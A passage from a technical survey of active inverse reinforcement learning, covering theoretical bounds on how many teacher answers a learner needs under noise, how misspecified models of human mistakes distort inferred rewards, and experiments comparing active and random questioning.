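Kääriäinen also proved a lower bound for noise in general. Let the noise rate ν be how often even the best rule mispredicts the teacher's answer. In the worst case, any active learner needs at least on the order of (ν/ε)² answers.

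An example shows where the square comes from. Suppose that 10% of the situations a learner will face are the same fork, where the walker takes the better route only 55% of the time, and that the walker makes no mistakes elsewhere. The noise rate is then about 5%. Choosing the wrong route at the fork adds 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.01 to the error. By Hoeffding's inequality, finding the better route with 95% confidence takes about 600 answers at that fork. An active learner can ask all 600 there, while a passive learner reaches the fork one time in ten and so needs about 6,000 answers in total. If the walker were right only 50.5% of the time, the wrong route would add 0.001 to the error, and the learners would need about 60,000 and 600,000 answers. Both counts grow as 1/ε², so the active learner's advantage stays tenfold.

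Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy give an even simpler example with only one situation. An active learner then has no choice of question, so it needs as many answers as a passive learner.

*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) settled a long-open question by proving that active learners always gain at least a constant factor under this kind of noise. The main term in the number of answers they need is smaller than for passive learning, by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best available rule. In the example above, that factor is 0.1, or twice the noise rate. The main term dominates when ε is small, so the result does not guarantee the same saving when only a few dozen questions have been asked.

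A learner can also lose the better rate when it has to estimate a frequency. In an example from *Activized Learning* (2011), the correct threshold depends on how often the teacher gives a certain answer in a separate situation, and no active learner improves on the passive rate of 1/ε. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty whenever the learner needs to know how much better one action is than another, as in the example where the penalty for mud is either 1 or 2.5.

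| Teacher's errors | Chosen answers | Random answers | What choosing improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or equally common at every gap | log(1/ε) | 1/ε | The rate |
| More common near the threshold (b = 1), formula unknown | 1/ε | 1/ε^1.5 | The rate |
| Boltzmann, with β known | 1/ε | 1/ε | The constant |
| Any kind, worst case | ν²/ε² | ν/ε² | The constant |

The first three rows are for a single threshold and assume that the learner's candidates include the right rule. According to Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, Kääriäinen showed that without this assumption, an active learner can need on the order of 1/ε² answers, even when the answers are noiseless.

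One way around these limits is to let the learner abstain. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy count each abstention as 0.49 errors, slightly less than the 0.5 expected from guessing. For a threshold, on the order of log²(1/ε) answers are then enough under any noise, because the learner can abstain in situations where the answers are almost as likely to be wrong as right. Zhu develops a computationally efficient method with a similar advantage.

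A learner whose goal is low regret gets some of this benefit without abstaining. A Boltzmann-rational teacher chooses almost at random between the best actions only where their values are nearly equal, and there the learner can pick either one with little regret. The learner still has to identify these situations, and *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) points out that active learners can't do this efficiently, even though they should stop asking about them.

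### A bound for noisy binary search over rewards

Melo and Lopes proved a bound for their version of binary search for noisy teachers. Let p be the probability that the teacher takes the best action and q the probability of each wrong one, and let p̂ and q̂ be the values the learner assumes. With N candidate rewards, the probability of choosing the wrong one after t answers is at most N(1 − λ)ᵗ, where

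λ = (p̂ − q̂)(p/p̂ − q/q̂) × min{(1 − c)/2, ¼}.

The number c measures how poorly the available questions divide the candidates. It is near 0 if the questions divide them well, and the bound is useless if c is 1. The learner needs at most ln(N/δ)/λ answers to choose the right candidate with probability 1 − δ.

Suppose there are 500 candidates and two actions, c is at most ½, and the required confidence is 95%. The bound is about 106 answers if the teacher is right 88% of the time and the learner assumes 75%, and about 1,200 if the teacher is right 62% of the time and the learner assumes 56%. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 8 answers in the first case, because the bound grows with the logarithm of that number.

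If the learner assumes the exact error rate, λ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. This comes from the method of proof and doesn't mean that the exact rate is a bad choice. Melo and Lopes used the exact rate in their own simulations, so the theorem doesn't cover those simulations.

The bound suits random slips much better than Boltzmann noise, because the assumed error rate has to exceed the true one in every state. A Boltzmann-rational teacher choosing between two nearly equal actions is wrong almost half the time, so p̂ and q̂ would have to be almost the same, and the bound would grow without limit. The theorem also requires the learner to identify the exact candidate, even if another would lead to almost equally good behaviour.

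### A guarantee on regret

Bajgar and colleagues prove a guarantee for PAC-EIG that bounds regret directly and covers Boltzmann-rational teachers. They describe it as the first guarantee for active inverse reinforcement learning from noisy demonstrations. Melo and Lopes's bound also allows for noise, but it concerns the probability of choosing the right candidate from a finite list, not regret.

The first theorem says that until some policy meets the goal of a regret below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, there is a state where a single answer is expected to provide at least

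I_min = δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / (4A²(A − 1)³S)

of information about the regret categories, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The second theorem says that the expected number of questions is at most the learner's initial uncertainty about those categories divided by I_min. The proof has three steps:

1. *Find a state where the learner may be making a serious mistake.* If a policy's total regret is ε or more, its action in at least one state must lose (1 − γ)ε or more. This state may differ from one candidate reward to another. But the candidates under which the policy does badly have a total probability of more than δ, and there are only S states, so one state must account for at least δ/S.
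2. *Show that an answer there is informative.* The learner's provisional action is the one most likely to be optimal, so it is optimal with probability at least 1/A. If it is optimal, the teacher takes any given alternative no more often. If an alternative is better by (1 − γ)ε, the teacher takes it at least exp(β(1 − γ)ε) times as often. The two possibilities predict different answers, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, turns this difference into a minimum amount of information.
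3. *Count the questions.* There are SA(A − 1) comparisons between a possible action and an alternative, with three categories each, so the initial uncertainty is at most SA(A − 1) ln 3. Each question removes at least I_min on average, so the learner must reach its goal before the uncertainty runs out.

The guarantee also holds if the teacher provides whole trajectories, because a trajectory is at least as informative as its first action.

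### Why the bound runs into the trillions

For a grid with 64 states and 4 actions, with β = 2, a discount factor of 0.9, and ε = δ = 0.1, the minimum information per answer is 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the initial uncertainty is at most 844 nats. Dividing the uncertainty by the information per answer gives about 2.4 trillion questions. In one of Bajgar and colleagues' experiments, on a grid with 100 states and β = 4, a weighted version of PAC-EIG met the same goal by question 50.

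The rationality level β affects the bound only through the squared term. In this example, β(1 − γ)ε is 0.02, so the theorem must cover a teacher who takes the better action only 2% more often than the worse one. Doubling β reduces the bound to about 600 billion. As β approaches zero, the bound goes to infinity, as it should, because random answers contain no information. As β grows, the bound falls only to about 930 million, even though one answer from a perfect teacher in each of the 64 states would be enough.

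The proof's estimate is so pessimistic because it combines worst-case assumptions at every step and then treats every question as if it were as uninformative as the worst one. At the fork where the mud costs 2 or 4, a single answer provides 0.47 bits, about a billion times the minimum. Answers to most early questions probably provide an amount of information closer to this than to the minimum.

The bound for PAC-EIG doesn't show that choosing questions helps, either. A learner could ask equally often in all 64 states and then copy the teacher's most frequent action in each. The teacher picks the best action in a state with a probability of at least ¼, so it picks an action that is worse by 0.01 with a probability at least 0.005 lower. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 620,000 answers per state, or 40 million in total, are enough to keep the regret below 0.1 with 90% probability. That total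 is 60,000 times lower than the bound for PAC-EIG, even though this learner doesn't choose its questions.

The theorem proves convergence for any finite environment and any prior, provided the learner knows β and computes the score exactly. Experiments are a much better guide to how many questions a real task needs.

### Guarantees that assume a perfect teacher

Other theoretical work on active inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem of noise by assuming that the teacher always acts optimally. Bajgar and colleagues cite two examples, *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) and *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022). Both papers study how much data a learner needs to recover the feasible set of rewards when it must also estimate the dynamics.

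These guarantees do not carry over to noisy teachers, because a single answer in a state no longer proves which action is optimal there.

The learner could try to replace each perfect answer with the majority of several noisy ones. With 64 states and two actions, if the teacher is right 88% of the time in every state, the learner needs 25 answers per state, or 1,600 in total, to be 95% confident that every majority is correct. If the teacher is right 62% of the time, the total rises to about 15,300. But a Boltzmann-rational teacher's accuracy approaches 50% as the two actions become equally good, so no fixed number of answers is always enough to tell which is better. The learner would therefore also have to keep rewards under which the majority's choice is slightly worse than the best action.

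## When the learner's model of the teacher's mistakes is wrong

Nobody has an exact model of how people make mistakes, so a learner usually assumes something at least slightly wrong. Some wrong assumptions affect only how confident the learner is, but others make it more confident in the wrong reward with every answer.

### A learner that stops too early

At the fork where the penalty for mud is either 2 or 4, a learner that assumes β = 2 raises its belief in one of these values from 0.50 to 0.88 after one answer. If the walker's true β is 0.5, the belief should rise only to 0.62. This overconfidence matters for an active learner because it also uses its confidence to decide when to stop. With a fixed number of answers, the error would do little harm, because the learner would still favour the penalty that more answers support.

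Suppose the learner stops asking questions once it is 95% sure. If it assumes β = 2, it stops when one penalty is ahead by two answers, but if it assumes β = 0.5, it waits for a lead of six.

| Assumed β | True β | Average number of answers | How often the conclusion is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 22 | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.9 | 0.0006% |

In the second row, the learner stops after about four answers with 98% confidence, but it is wrong more than a quarter of the time. In the last row, it only asks about five unnecessary questions. Assuming a β that is too low is therefore safer than assuming one that is too high when the goal is to identify the better option. An error in either direction distorts the estimate of how much better that option is.

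### Mistakes that more answers make worse

The short-sighted walker, who looks only one step ahead, always goes around mud that has a penalty of 2. A learner that assumes β = 2 treats each trip as evidence that the penalty is 4. After five trips, it assigns a penalty of 4 a probability 22,000 times that of the true value.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly which errors a learner can tolerate in its model of the teacher if it has unlimited data from one environment. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann formula finds the right optimal policies if the teacher takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. A walker who is tired at some forks and alert at others meets this condition, but the short-sighted walker does not. To rank all policies correctly, the learner needs a teacher who follows the formula,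 although the learner may have the wrong β. A learner that assumes a perfect teacher cannot tolerate any error in that assumption.

The first of these results also requires that some candidate reward reproduces the teacher's behaviour exactly. This requirement is easy to meet if every state can have its own reward, but much harder if the reward has only a few weights. In the latter case, a β that varies between features can distort the trade-offs, as with the robot that passed too close to the laptop.

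### Can a small error in the model cause a large error in the reward?

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one alarming result and one reassuring one. The alarming result applies to continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any set of demonstrations, there is a possible teacher who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes in every state, but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers.

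In Hong and colleagues' example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the learner sees only one action. The teacher's bias makes actions in a tiny interval around that number a billion times more likely, but only if the reward parameter is below 0.001. The interval can be so narrow that the teacher's overall behaviour hardly changes. The observed action is then strong evidence for a parameter near 0, but a learner that doesn't know about the bias could infer one near 1. They consider such contrived biases unlikely in practice.

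The reassuring result is that, under certain conditions,

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D.

D measures the error in the learner's model. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference between the log-probabilities that the teacher's real policy and the learner's model give to the teacher's actions. The main condition is that the log-probability of every action curves downwards by at least c everywhere as a function of the reward parameters.

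For a Boltzmann-rational walker, this curvature is the Fisher information, β²p(1 − p). If β is 2 and the penalty for mud is between 2 and 4, c is 0.42 and the factor 2/c is about 5, so the bound is useful. If the penalty could be anything from 0 to 10, c falls to about 0.000003 and the factor rises to 600,000. The bound then guarantees nothing in practice, because at the extremes the walker almost never makes a mistake, so its behaviour hardly depends on the exact penalty.

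Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in three grid worlds and a moon-landing game. In the grid worlds, the learner had to infer the reward for reaching a goal, and the teacher could instead go to a nearer square with a reward of 1. Moves did not go as intended 30% of the time. Some simulated teachers underestimated this risk, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. In the moon-landing game, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad, and the teachers either misjudged the engine's power or had not finished training.

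Ten people then played a version of the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled human play and used it as the teacher. They then changed the learner's model of the teacher step by step, from near-optimal play towards this policy. As the model became more accurate, the error in the inferred reward shrank, as it had with the simulated teachers.

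These results are encouraging, but each task had only one unknown number, so no two parts of the reward could offset each other. The test with human data also improved the learner's model of the teacher by mixing in the correct model, whereas in practice a researcher might correct one bias and leave another in place.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. A small error in the assumed discount factor can make the learner reject the true reward and accept its opposite. On the map with a garden and a courtyard, suppose the garden is worth 10 and the courtyard, one step later, is worth −11. A perfect walker with a discount factor of 0.90 values this route at 10 − 0.90 × 11 = 0.1 and prefers it to the street, which is worth 0. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 values the same route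 at −0.01, so it rejects the true reward. With the same discount factor, the opposite reward, −10 for the garden and 11 for the courtyard, gives the route a value of 0.01 and fits the walker's choice.

Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics, however small, can make the inferred reward very different from the true one. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in reverse. For some rewards, a tiny error in either assumption leads to a distance of about 0.5 or more between the inferred reward and the true one. Small changes in the teacher's policy can be just as damaging.

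The two papers differ mainly in what they count as a large error. Hong and colleagues' condition requires nonzero curvature in every direction, which rules out rewards that offset each other. Skalse and Abate object to measuring the squared distance between rewards, since two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but rank all policies in reverse. Their own scale, however, ignores how much the policies differ in value. The reversed reward loses the learner at most 0.1 per trip on the original map, but makes it avoid a garden worth 10 on the map with a gate from the garden straight home. Skalse and Abate's warning is therefore most relevant when the learner will use the reward in a new environment. They suggest that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of these failures, provided that the true reward stays among them.

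### Separating preferences from biases

The learner could try to infer the teacher's biases along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never separate the two. A walker who steps into the mud may prefer the short route and choose well, or prefer the long route and choose badly. The Boltzmann formula has the same ambiguity, because reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves every probability unchanged.

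Armstrong and Mindermann call any rule that turns a reward into behaviour a *planner*. For any reward and any behaviour, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. Watching the teacher in more environments doesn't help, because some planner also turns any given reward into the teacher's behaviour across all of them. If the learner can't rule out any reward, then whatever it does, its regret under some reward is at least half the maximum possible.

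An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

They also argue, less formally, that the true explanation is more complex than these. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

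That last step is open to doubt. The true explanation may be complex and still be the shortest description of the behaviour, if the behaviour comes from people pursuing goals imperfectly. The absurd explanations must describe the same behaviour, and the shortest way to do that might be to derive it from the true explanation. However, this argument doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, in which the person has the opposite goals and a planner that always works against those goals, because that explanation is about as simple as the true one.

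A learner can exclude the reversed explanation by assuming that people usually do better than chance. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, one that the learner can't derive from observation. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and others tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. But a little prior knowledge can help a lot. If the learner knows that the walker dislikes every extra dry square equally, a choice between two dry paths can reveal short-sightedness.

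### Questions that hide the error

An active learner may never ask that question. Suppose one dry path has three squares and another has five. The learner expects a far-sighted walker with β = 2 to take the shorter path 98% of the time. Neither path crosses mud, so the question's expected information gain about the reward is zero. But the short-sighted walker sees no difference between the first squares and takes each path half the time. A passive learner might come across this fork by chance and notice that the walker's choices don't match its prediction. The active learner keeps asking about mud, and every answer it gets is consistent with a very large penalty for mud.

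A hidden error doesn't always do harm, though. Suppose the mud's true penalty is 2, the learner considers any value from 0 to 10, and it can set the total penalty of the dry path. It assumes the Boltzmann formula with β = 2, but 10% of the walker's choices are random. An active learner soon sets the dry path's penalty close to 2 in every query. The random choices favour neither route, so its estimate still settles at 2.

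A passive learner that sees dry paths with random penalties between 0 and 10 must also fit the teacher's mistakes at large gaps, which the formula treats as almost impossible. Its estimate settles at about 2.3, however many answers it gets. But those mistakes are clear evidence that the formula is wrong, and the active learner rarely sees any.

Choosing questions therefore protects the learner if the teacher's unexpected mistakes occur on easy questions, which the learner skips, but does harm if they occur on the questions it prefers, as with the walker who is unexpectedly tired at the muddy fork. Hong and colleagues' bound is consistent with this, although it doesn't cover active learning. D averages the model's error over the states the teacher visits, and an active learner would replace those with the states it asks about.

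### Questions that test the model

The learner can also choose questions that help it find errors in its own model. It could give a 10% probability to the walker being short-sighted, rather than assuming far-sightedness, and choose questions that are informative about both the reward and the type of walker. The choice between the two dry paths then has an information gain of 0.13 bits instead of zero. The fork where the mud has a penalty of 2 or 4 still provides more, about 0.5 bits, so the learner would start there and test the walker's foresight later.

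Changing the environment can serve the same purpose. On the map with the gate, the walker goes through the garden, which rules out the reversed rewards of −10 and 11. Rewards of 10 and −10.9 are close to the true rewards, and they fit the walker's choices on both maps even if the learner assumes the wrong discount factor.

This approach can detect only the kinds of error that the learner considers. A simpler safeguard is to set aside some questions for which the learner already knows the relevant rewards and compare the teacher's answers with the learner's predictions. In ten choices between the two dry paths, the learner would predict about ten choices of the shorter one, but the short-sighted walker would choose it only about five times. The difference would show that the learner's model of the teacher was wrong, but not what was wrong with it.

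### Doing about as well as the teacher

Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee for choosing environments to teachers who don't quite fit the learner's model. They assume the teacher behaves in every available environment as the model predicts for one slightly different reward. A person who is a little mistaken about the task would fit this assumption. The learner's estimate then approaches that different reward, and a learner that acts on it loses about as much as the teacher does.

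One part of the learner's regret therefore still shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other is proportional to the teacher's worst-case regret, and more demonstrations don't remove it. The constants in the proof allow this second part to be up to about 16 times the teacher's regret, so "about as well as the teacher" is a loose description.

A wrong β is a special case, because it has the same effect as multiplying the reward by the ratio of the true β to the assumed one. The teacher's regret is then at most proportional to

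(true β / assumed β − 1)².

If the learner assumes β = 2, this factor is 0.01 when the true β is 1.8 and 0.25 when the true β is 1. A wrong scale matters here because Villin and colleagues include the bonus for randomness when they measure value.

The formal result covers only very small mismatches. With the settings used in the experiments, the two rewards may differ by at most about 0.000005, on a scale where the whole reward has a size of up to 1. The result also excludes the short-sighted walker, who takes the dry path around mud with a penalty of 2, whether that path has three squares or ten. To explain the ten-square choice, the penalty would have to be more than 10, which is over five times the actual one. The simulated teachers in the experiments fitted the learner's model exactly, so the experiments don't show how well active selection works when there is a mismatch.

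Another option is to assume only a limit on how much reward the teacher's mistakes lose, and keep the whole feasible set of rewards. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) chooses the action whose worst possible loss over such a set is smallest. In the earlier example of two walkers with declared limits, the penalty for mud was between 2.5 and 4. Stepping in the mud could lose up to 1 and going round it up to 0.5, so the learner goes round. The worst-case loss of 0.5 also helps the learner decide whether to ask more questions.

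This protection fails if a declared limit is too tight. If the second walker loses 1 by going round, rather than the declared 0.5, the penalty for mud is 2, which is outside the range the learner considers. Going round then loses twice the supposed maximum.

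## Active and passive learners compared in experiments

In theory, choosing questions can save almost all of the teacher's answers or almost none, so only experiments can show how large the advantage is in a given task. Most experiments compare a learner that chooses its questions with one that asks random questions of the same kind. Random questions are a stronger baseline than watching the teacher's everyday behaviour because they also cover rare situations. A learner with a modest advantage over random questions might therefore have a much larger one over a learner that only watches.

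### When random questions already work well

Brown and colleagues tested their value-at-risk score on 8 × 8 grids in which 48 features determined the reward. A simulated teacher answered each question with one action. Policy loss fell faster when the learner chose questions by value at risk than when it chose them at random or by policy entropy.

In a second test, the learner showed the teacher a path of eight steps, and the teacher marked the good and bad stretches. Choosing questions by value at risk worked only a little better than choosing them at random. Brown and colleagues attributed this to the grids, which had so many features and rewards that the learner could learn something from almost any path. They then built grids with few features, rewards and informative starting squares, and the advantage was much larger. In a similar grid with a barrier, a learner asking random questions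 needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as one using value at risk to bring its worst-case loss below 0.01. They designed these grids to bring out the difference, so 3.45 is better read as an example of what is possible than as a typical figure.

In another experiment, a simulated robot learned to set a table. One task was to put a vase in the centre of the table without placing it on any of four other objects, and another was to put a spoon in a bowl among six distracting objects. For each question, the robot generated 50 arrangements of the objects and asked about the one with the highest value at risk. Across 100 trials, its placements in 200 new arrangements were closer to the right spot than those of a robot that asked about random arrangements. The value at risk also stayed above the robot's actual worst error, so the robot could have used it to decide when to stop asking.

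In a highway simulation, the researchers drove the car themselves with a keyboard. The learner's questions moved towards rarer situations as it saw more driving. The test had no true reward to measure regret against and no comparison with random questions, so it only illustrates what such a learner asks.

Bajgar and colleagues found a similar pattern with noisy teachers. They ran each test 16 times with different random rewards, and the learner always knew the teacher's β. On the small grid with the jail, the learner found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in every run with either of their two information scores.

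A harder grid had 100 squares, each with its own unknown reward, and a teacher with β = 4 who gave one action per question. The walk could start from only two squares, so much of the grid hardly mattered. The weighted version of PAC-EIG reached zero regret by question 50, after querying at most half the squares. Value at risk and Reward-EIG lagged behind.

On a 64-square grid, with a teacher at β = 2 and a walk that could start on any square, the information scores led to lower regret than all the earlier methods except value at risk, which did about as well. A learner gains less from identifying the important squares when every square is important.

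The noise in these tests was fairly harmless because most of the teacher's mistakes were only slightly worse than the best action. Rewards typically differed by about 2 or more between neighboring squares, and a teacher with β = 2 picks the worse of two actions whose values differ by 2 only 1.8% of the time.

### Counting effort instead of questions

Some questions take more work to answer than others, so the number of questions can mislead. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum compared learners by both the number of questions and the work of answering them. Their learner showed the teacher an eight-step path, chosen for its expected information about the reward, and the teacher cut it into good and bad stretches. This took two cuts on average and gave the learner eight labels. A second learner used policy entropy to pick eight separate states and asked for the right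 action in each. A third asked for critiques of random paths. The simulated teacher made no mistakes, and each test covered 100 random grids.

On grids with 48 features, the critique learner did much better per round than the learner that showed random paths. It started behind the policy-entropy learner but slowly caught up, and it was the best of the three when measured by effort.

That last result depends on how Cui and Niekum count effort. They assume that marking a cut takes as much effort as demonstrating one action, although the teacher has to judge all eight steps to know where to cut. If a cut took four times as much effort as an action, a round would take the teacher the same effort with either learner, and the critique learner would lose its early advantage.

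Cui and Niekum also made 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels unreliable. At 40%, the critique learner did better when it assumed a lower β, which fits the earlier finding that underestimating β is safer than overestimating it. They did not run this test on the other two learners, so it doesn't show how noise affects the advantage of choosing questions.

### The learning method can matter more than the questions

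*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, by Zhou and Bıyık, compares questions chosen by the learner with random questions for five ways of training a neural network to predict rewards. The methods differ in how they represent the network's uncertainty, which the learner needs to compute information gain. The 12 tasks included running robots, a robot hand and mazes.

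Each learner started with 8 comparisons and then asked for 60 more from a pool of 150,000. The simulated teacher followed the Boltzmann formula and gave the wrong answer about 5% to 15% of the time, depending on the task. Zhou and Bıyık scored how well each learner predicted 3,000 other comparisons over the whole questioning. The table shows how much this score rose when the learner chose its questions by information gain. The p-value is the probability of seeing such a rise if choosing questions this way made no difference.

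| How the learner represents its uncertainty | Gain from choosing | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around the best fit) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the network's last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Kalman filter on a few combinations of parameters | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

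Three of the five methods clearly learned better when they chose their questions. The Kalman filter, Zhou and Bıyık's own method, learned almost as well from random questions. Dropout gained nothing from choosing, probably because it estimates the network's uncertainty poorly. Among learners that chose their questions, switching from dropout to the Kalman filter raised the score by 0.25, about twice the largest gain from choosing questions.

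Information gain was the only score with which all five methods did at least about as well as with random questions. With simpler scores, such as how much the sampled networks disagree, some methods did worse than with random questions. When Zhou and Bıyık trained policies on the learned rewards, all the active learners performed similarly, so better predictions of the teacher's answers did not lead to noticeably better behaviour.

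A learner can benefit from choosing which demonstrations to use, even when it receives no new information. In *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2020) studied a learner that had a fixed set of demonstrations and could not ask for more. It adjusted its reward estimate in steps that became smaller over time. At each step, it could use all the demonstrations or only those that its current estimate already explained fairly well, adding harder ones later.

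On three grids with 100 demonstrations each, starting with the easier demonstrations roughly halved the final error, for example from 0.052 to 0.026. On the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the error fell from 0.050 to 0.028. An exact Bayesian learner would gain nothing from this, because the order of the demonstrations does not affect its posterior. But for learners that adjust their estimate step by step, some of the apparent benefit of asking good questions may come from receiving the answers in a helpful order.

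### Thirty simulated users of an assistive device

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, by Park and Collins, is a more demanding test of active learning with noisy teachers. It simulates people who use an assistive device, such as a powered exoskeleton that helps them walk. The device has eight adjustable settings, and the learner has to find out what each user wants from it. Each question has three stages:

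1. The learner picks new settings, and the user tries them for about two minutes.
2. Sensors measure eight outcomes, such as how much energy the user spends.
3. The user says whether the new settings are better or worse than the previous ones.

The learner can't predict how a user's body will respond to the device, so it can't predict which outcomes a question will compare. It therefore learns how the settings affect the outcomes while also learning how much the user values each combination of them.

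Park and Collins simulated 30 users, each with their own randomly generated responses and preferences, and added three kinds of noise. The device applied settings that differed from the requested ones by about 2% of their range. Users therefore judged slightly different settings from those requested, but the learner also measured the outcomes they actually experienced, with errors of about 5% of the range. The users' judgements were noisy too. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, a user picked the worse option 24% of the time when the options differed by 0.02, 7.9% at 0.04 and 0.2% at 0.08.

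The experiment compared choosing settings at random with two active methods. One chose the settings with the highest information gain about the reward, based on the outcomes the learner expected. The other, *boundary lookahead*, chose the settings that would most reduce the learner's uncertainty about 32 other promising settings it might compare next. The table shows how many questions each method needed before the learner correctly predicted the better of two options 90% of the time, and how long a user would take to answer them.

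| How the learner chose the settings | Questions | User's time |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 32 hours |
| Information gain | 563 | 19 hours |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 14 hours |

Boundary lookahead needed 57% fewer questions than random choice, but 14 hours of questions is still a lot to ask of one person. Most of that time is spent distinguishing nearly equal options. When the test included only pairs that differed by at least 0.08, boundary lookahead reached the same accuracy after about 50 questions, or less than two hours. A user who only wants a comfortable device may not need the other 12 hours of questions.

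Information gain was less dependable. It did worse than random questions on the easiest comparisons, and it needed more questions than random selection with the largest number of outcomes tested. An active learner never has to do worse than a passive one, but it sometimes does when it uses a standard score. Park and Collins attribute the poor results to information gain's tendency to favour regions where the learner has hardly any data.

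Choosing good questions could not make up for a reward model that was too simple. A learner that assumed the reward was a weighted sum of the outcomes never reached 90% accuracy, even with boundary lookahead. Leaving out an outcome the user cared about also did much more harm than including irrelevant ones.

### Why noise increased the advantage

When Park and Collins increased the noise, every method needed more questions, but both active methods saved a larger percentage of questions. This seems to contradict the theory, because in the search for the mud penalty, the walker's mistakes reduced the advantage of choosing questions from a factor of 50 at β = 20 to a factor of 5 at β = 2.

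Noise in the teacher's answers can increase or reduce an active learner's advantage, depending on why choosing questions helps. In the search for the mud penalty, choosing helps because the learner can place each question very close to the threshold. Noise makes answers near the threshold less reliable, so precise placement helps less.

Choosing its questions can also help the learner avoid those that noise has made useless. Suppose mud has a penalty of either 2 or 4 per square, and the learner can ask about ten forks. One fork offers a choice between a full square of mud and a dry path with a penalty of 3. Each of the other nine offers a choice between a puddle a tenth of that size and a dry path with a penalty of 0.3. A perfect walker's choice at any of the ten forks shows whether the mud penalty is 2 or 4, so the learner gains nothing by choosing among them.

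With β = 2, the walker is right 88% of the time at the full square, where an answer provides 0.47 bits, but only 55% of the time at a puddle, where an answer provides 0.007 bits. A learner that picks forks at random gets about 0.054 bits per answer, so it needs roughly nine times as many answers as one that always asks about the full square. Without noise, the two learners would need the same number.

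Both effects probably occur in Park and Collins's simulation. The users were often wrong about close comparisons and almost never about clear ones, so a learner that chose questions by information gain could avoid pairs that were too close to be useful. The simulation's target of 90% accuracy is also fairly coarse. The theoretical results least favourable to active learning apply as the target error becomes ever smaller, which forces the learner to ask about close comparisons.

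However, both active methods scored questions with a formula that included the true size of the noise in the users' judgements. A learner that had to guess the noise level would be less able to tell which questions to avoid, so the increase in its advantage might be smaller.

### Users whose bodies adapt

People who start using an exoskeleton gradually learn to move with it, so the same settings produce different outcomes over time. Park and Collins simulated this *motor adaptation* by shifting each user's responses smoothly from an initial pattern to a final one. The shift was 95% complete after 200 questions, or 400 minutes of use. In earlier research, real people took about 330 minutes to adapt.

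The user's preferences stay the same throughout, unlike those of the walker who is still finding out how unpleasant mud is. But the learner's knowledge of which outcomes the settings will produce goes out of date, so it gave older trials less weight. It chose the rate of this reduction that best predicted trials it had set aside.

Late in the session, the learner that gave old trials less weight predicted outcomes better than one that weighted all trials equally, and almost as well as one that knew each user's true rate of adaptation. The differences were modest because measurement noise limited the accuracy of all three. Giving old trials less weight should also make the learner less certain about settings it tried early, and so more likely to try them again. Park and Collins did not test whether adaptation changes the advantage of active over random questions.

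### Eighteen people with a joystick

In *Give Me an Example Like This*, Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2024) tested active learning with real teachers. Their learner already knows the reward and uses demonstrations to find a good policy faster. This is not inverse reinforcement learning, but the learner faces the same problem of deciding which demonstrations to ask for.

The task was to steer a point past obstacles to a fixed goal. The learner practised by itself and recorded the error in its predictions of future reward on each of its last 20 attempts. When the error on an attempt was particularly large, the learner asked for a complete demonstration from the starting position where the error had been largest.

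In the first test, a path-planning program acting as the teacher provided 60 demonstrations. The active learner matched the teacher's success rate after about 40,000 steps of practice, while a passive learner, whose demonstrations started from random positions, took about 97,000. On two harder versions of the task, only the active learner reached the teacher's level.

Eighteen people then taught the easiest version with a joystick. Each gave 60 demonstrations, or the equivalent number of steps, under each of three conditions. In the passive condition, participants chose the starting positions. In the "interrupting" condition, the learner stopped during an attempt and went back a few moments, and the participant took over for the next few steps. In the third condition, the learner chose the starting positions and participants gave complete demonstrations from them. Participants rated their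 mental effort on a standard workload questionnaire.

| | Person chooses | Learner interrupts | Learner asks for complete demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice steps needed | 93,000 | 69,000 | 54,000 |
| Mental demand | 9.1 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
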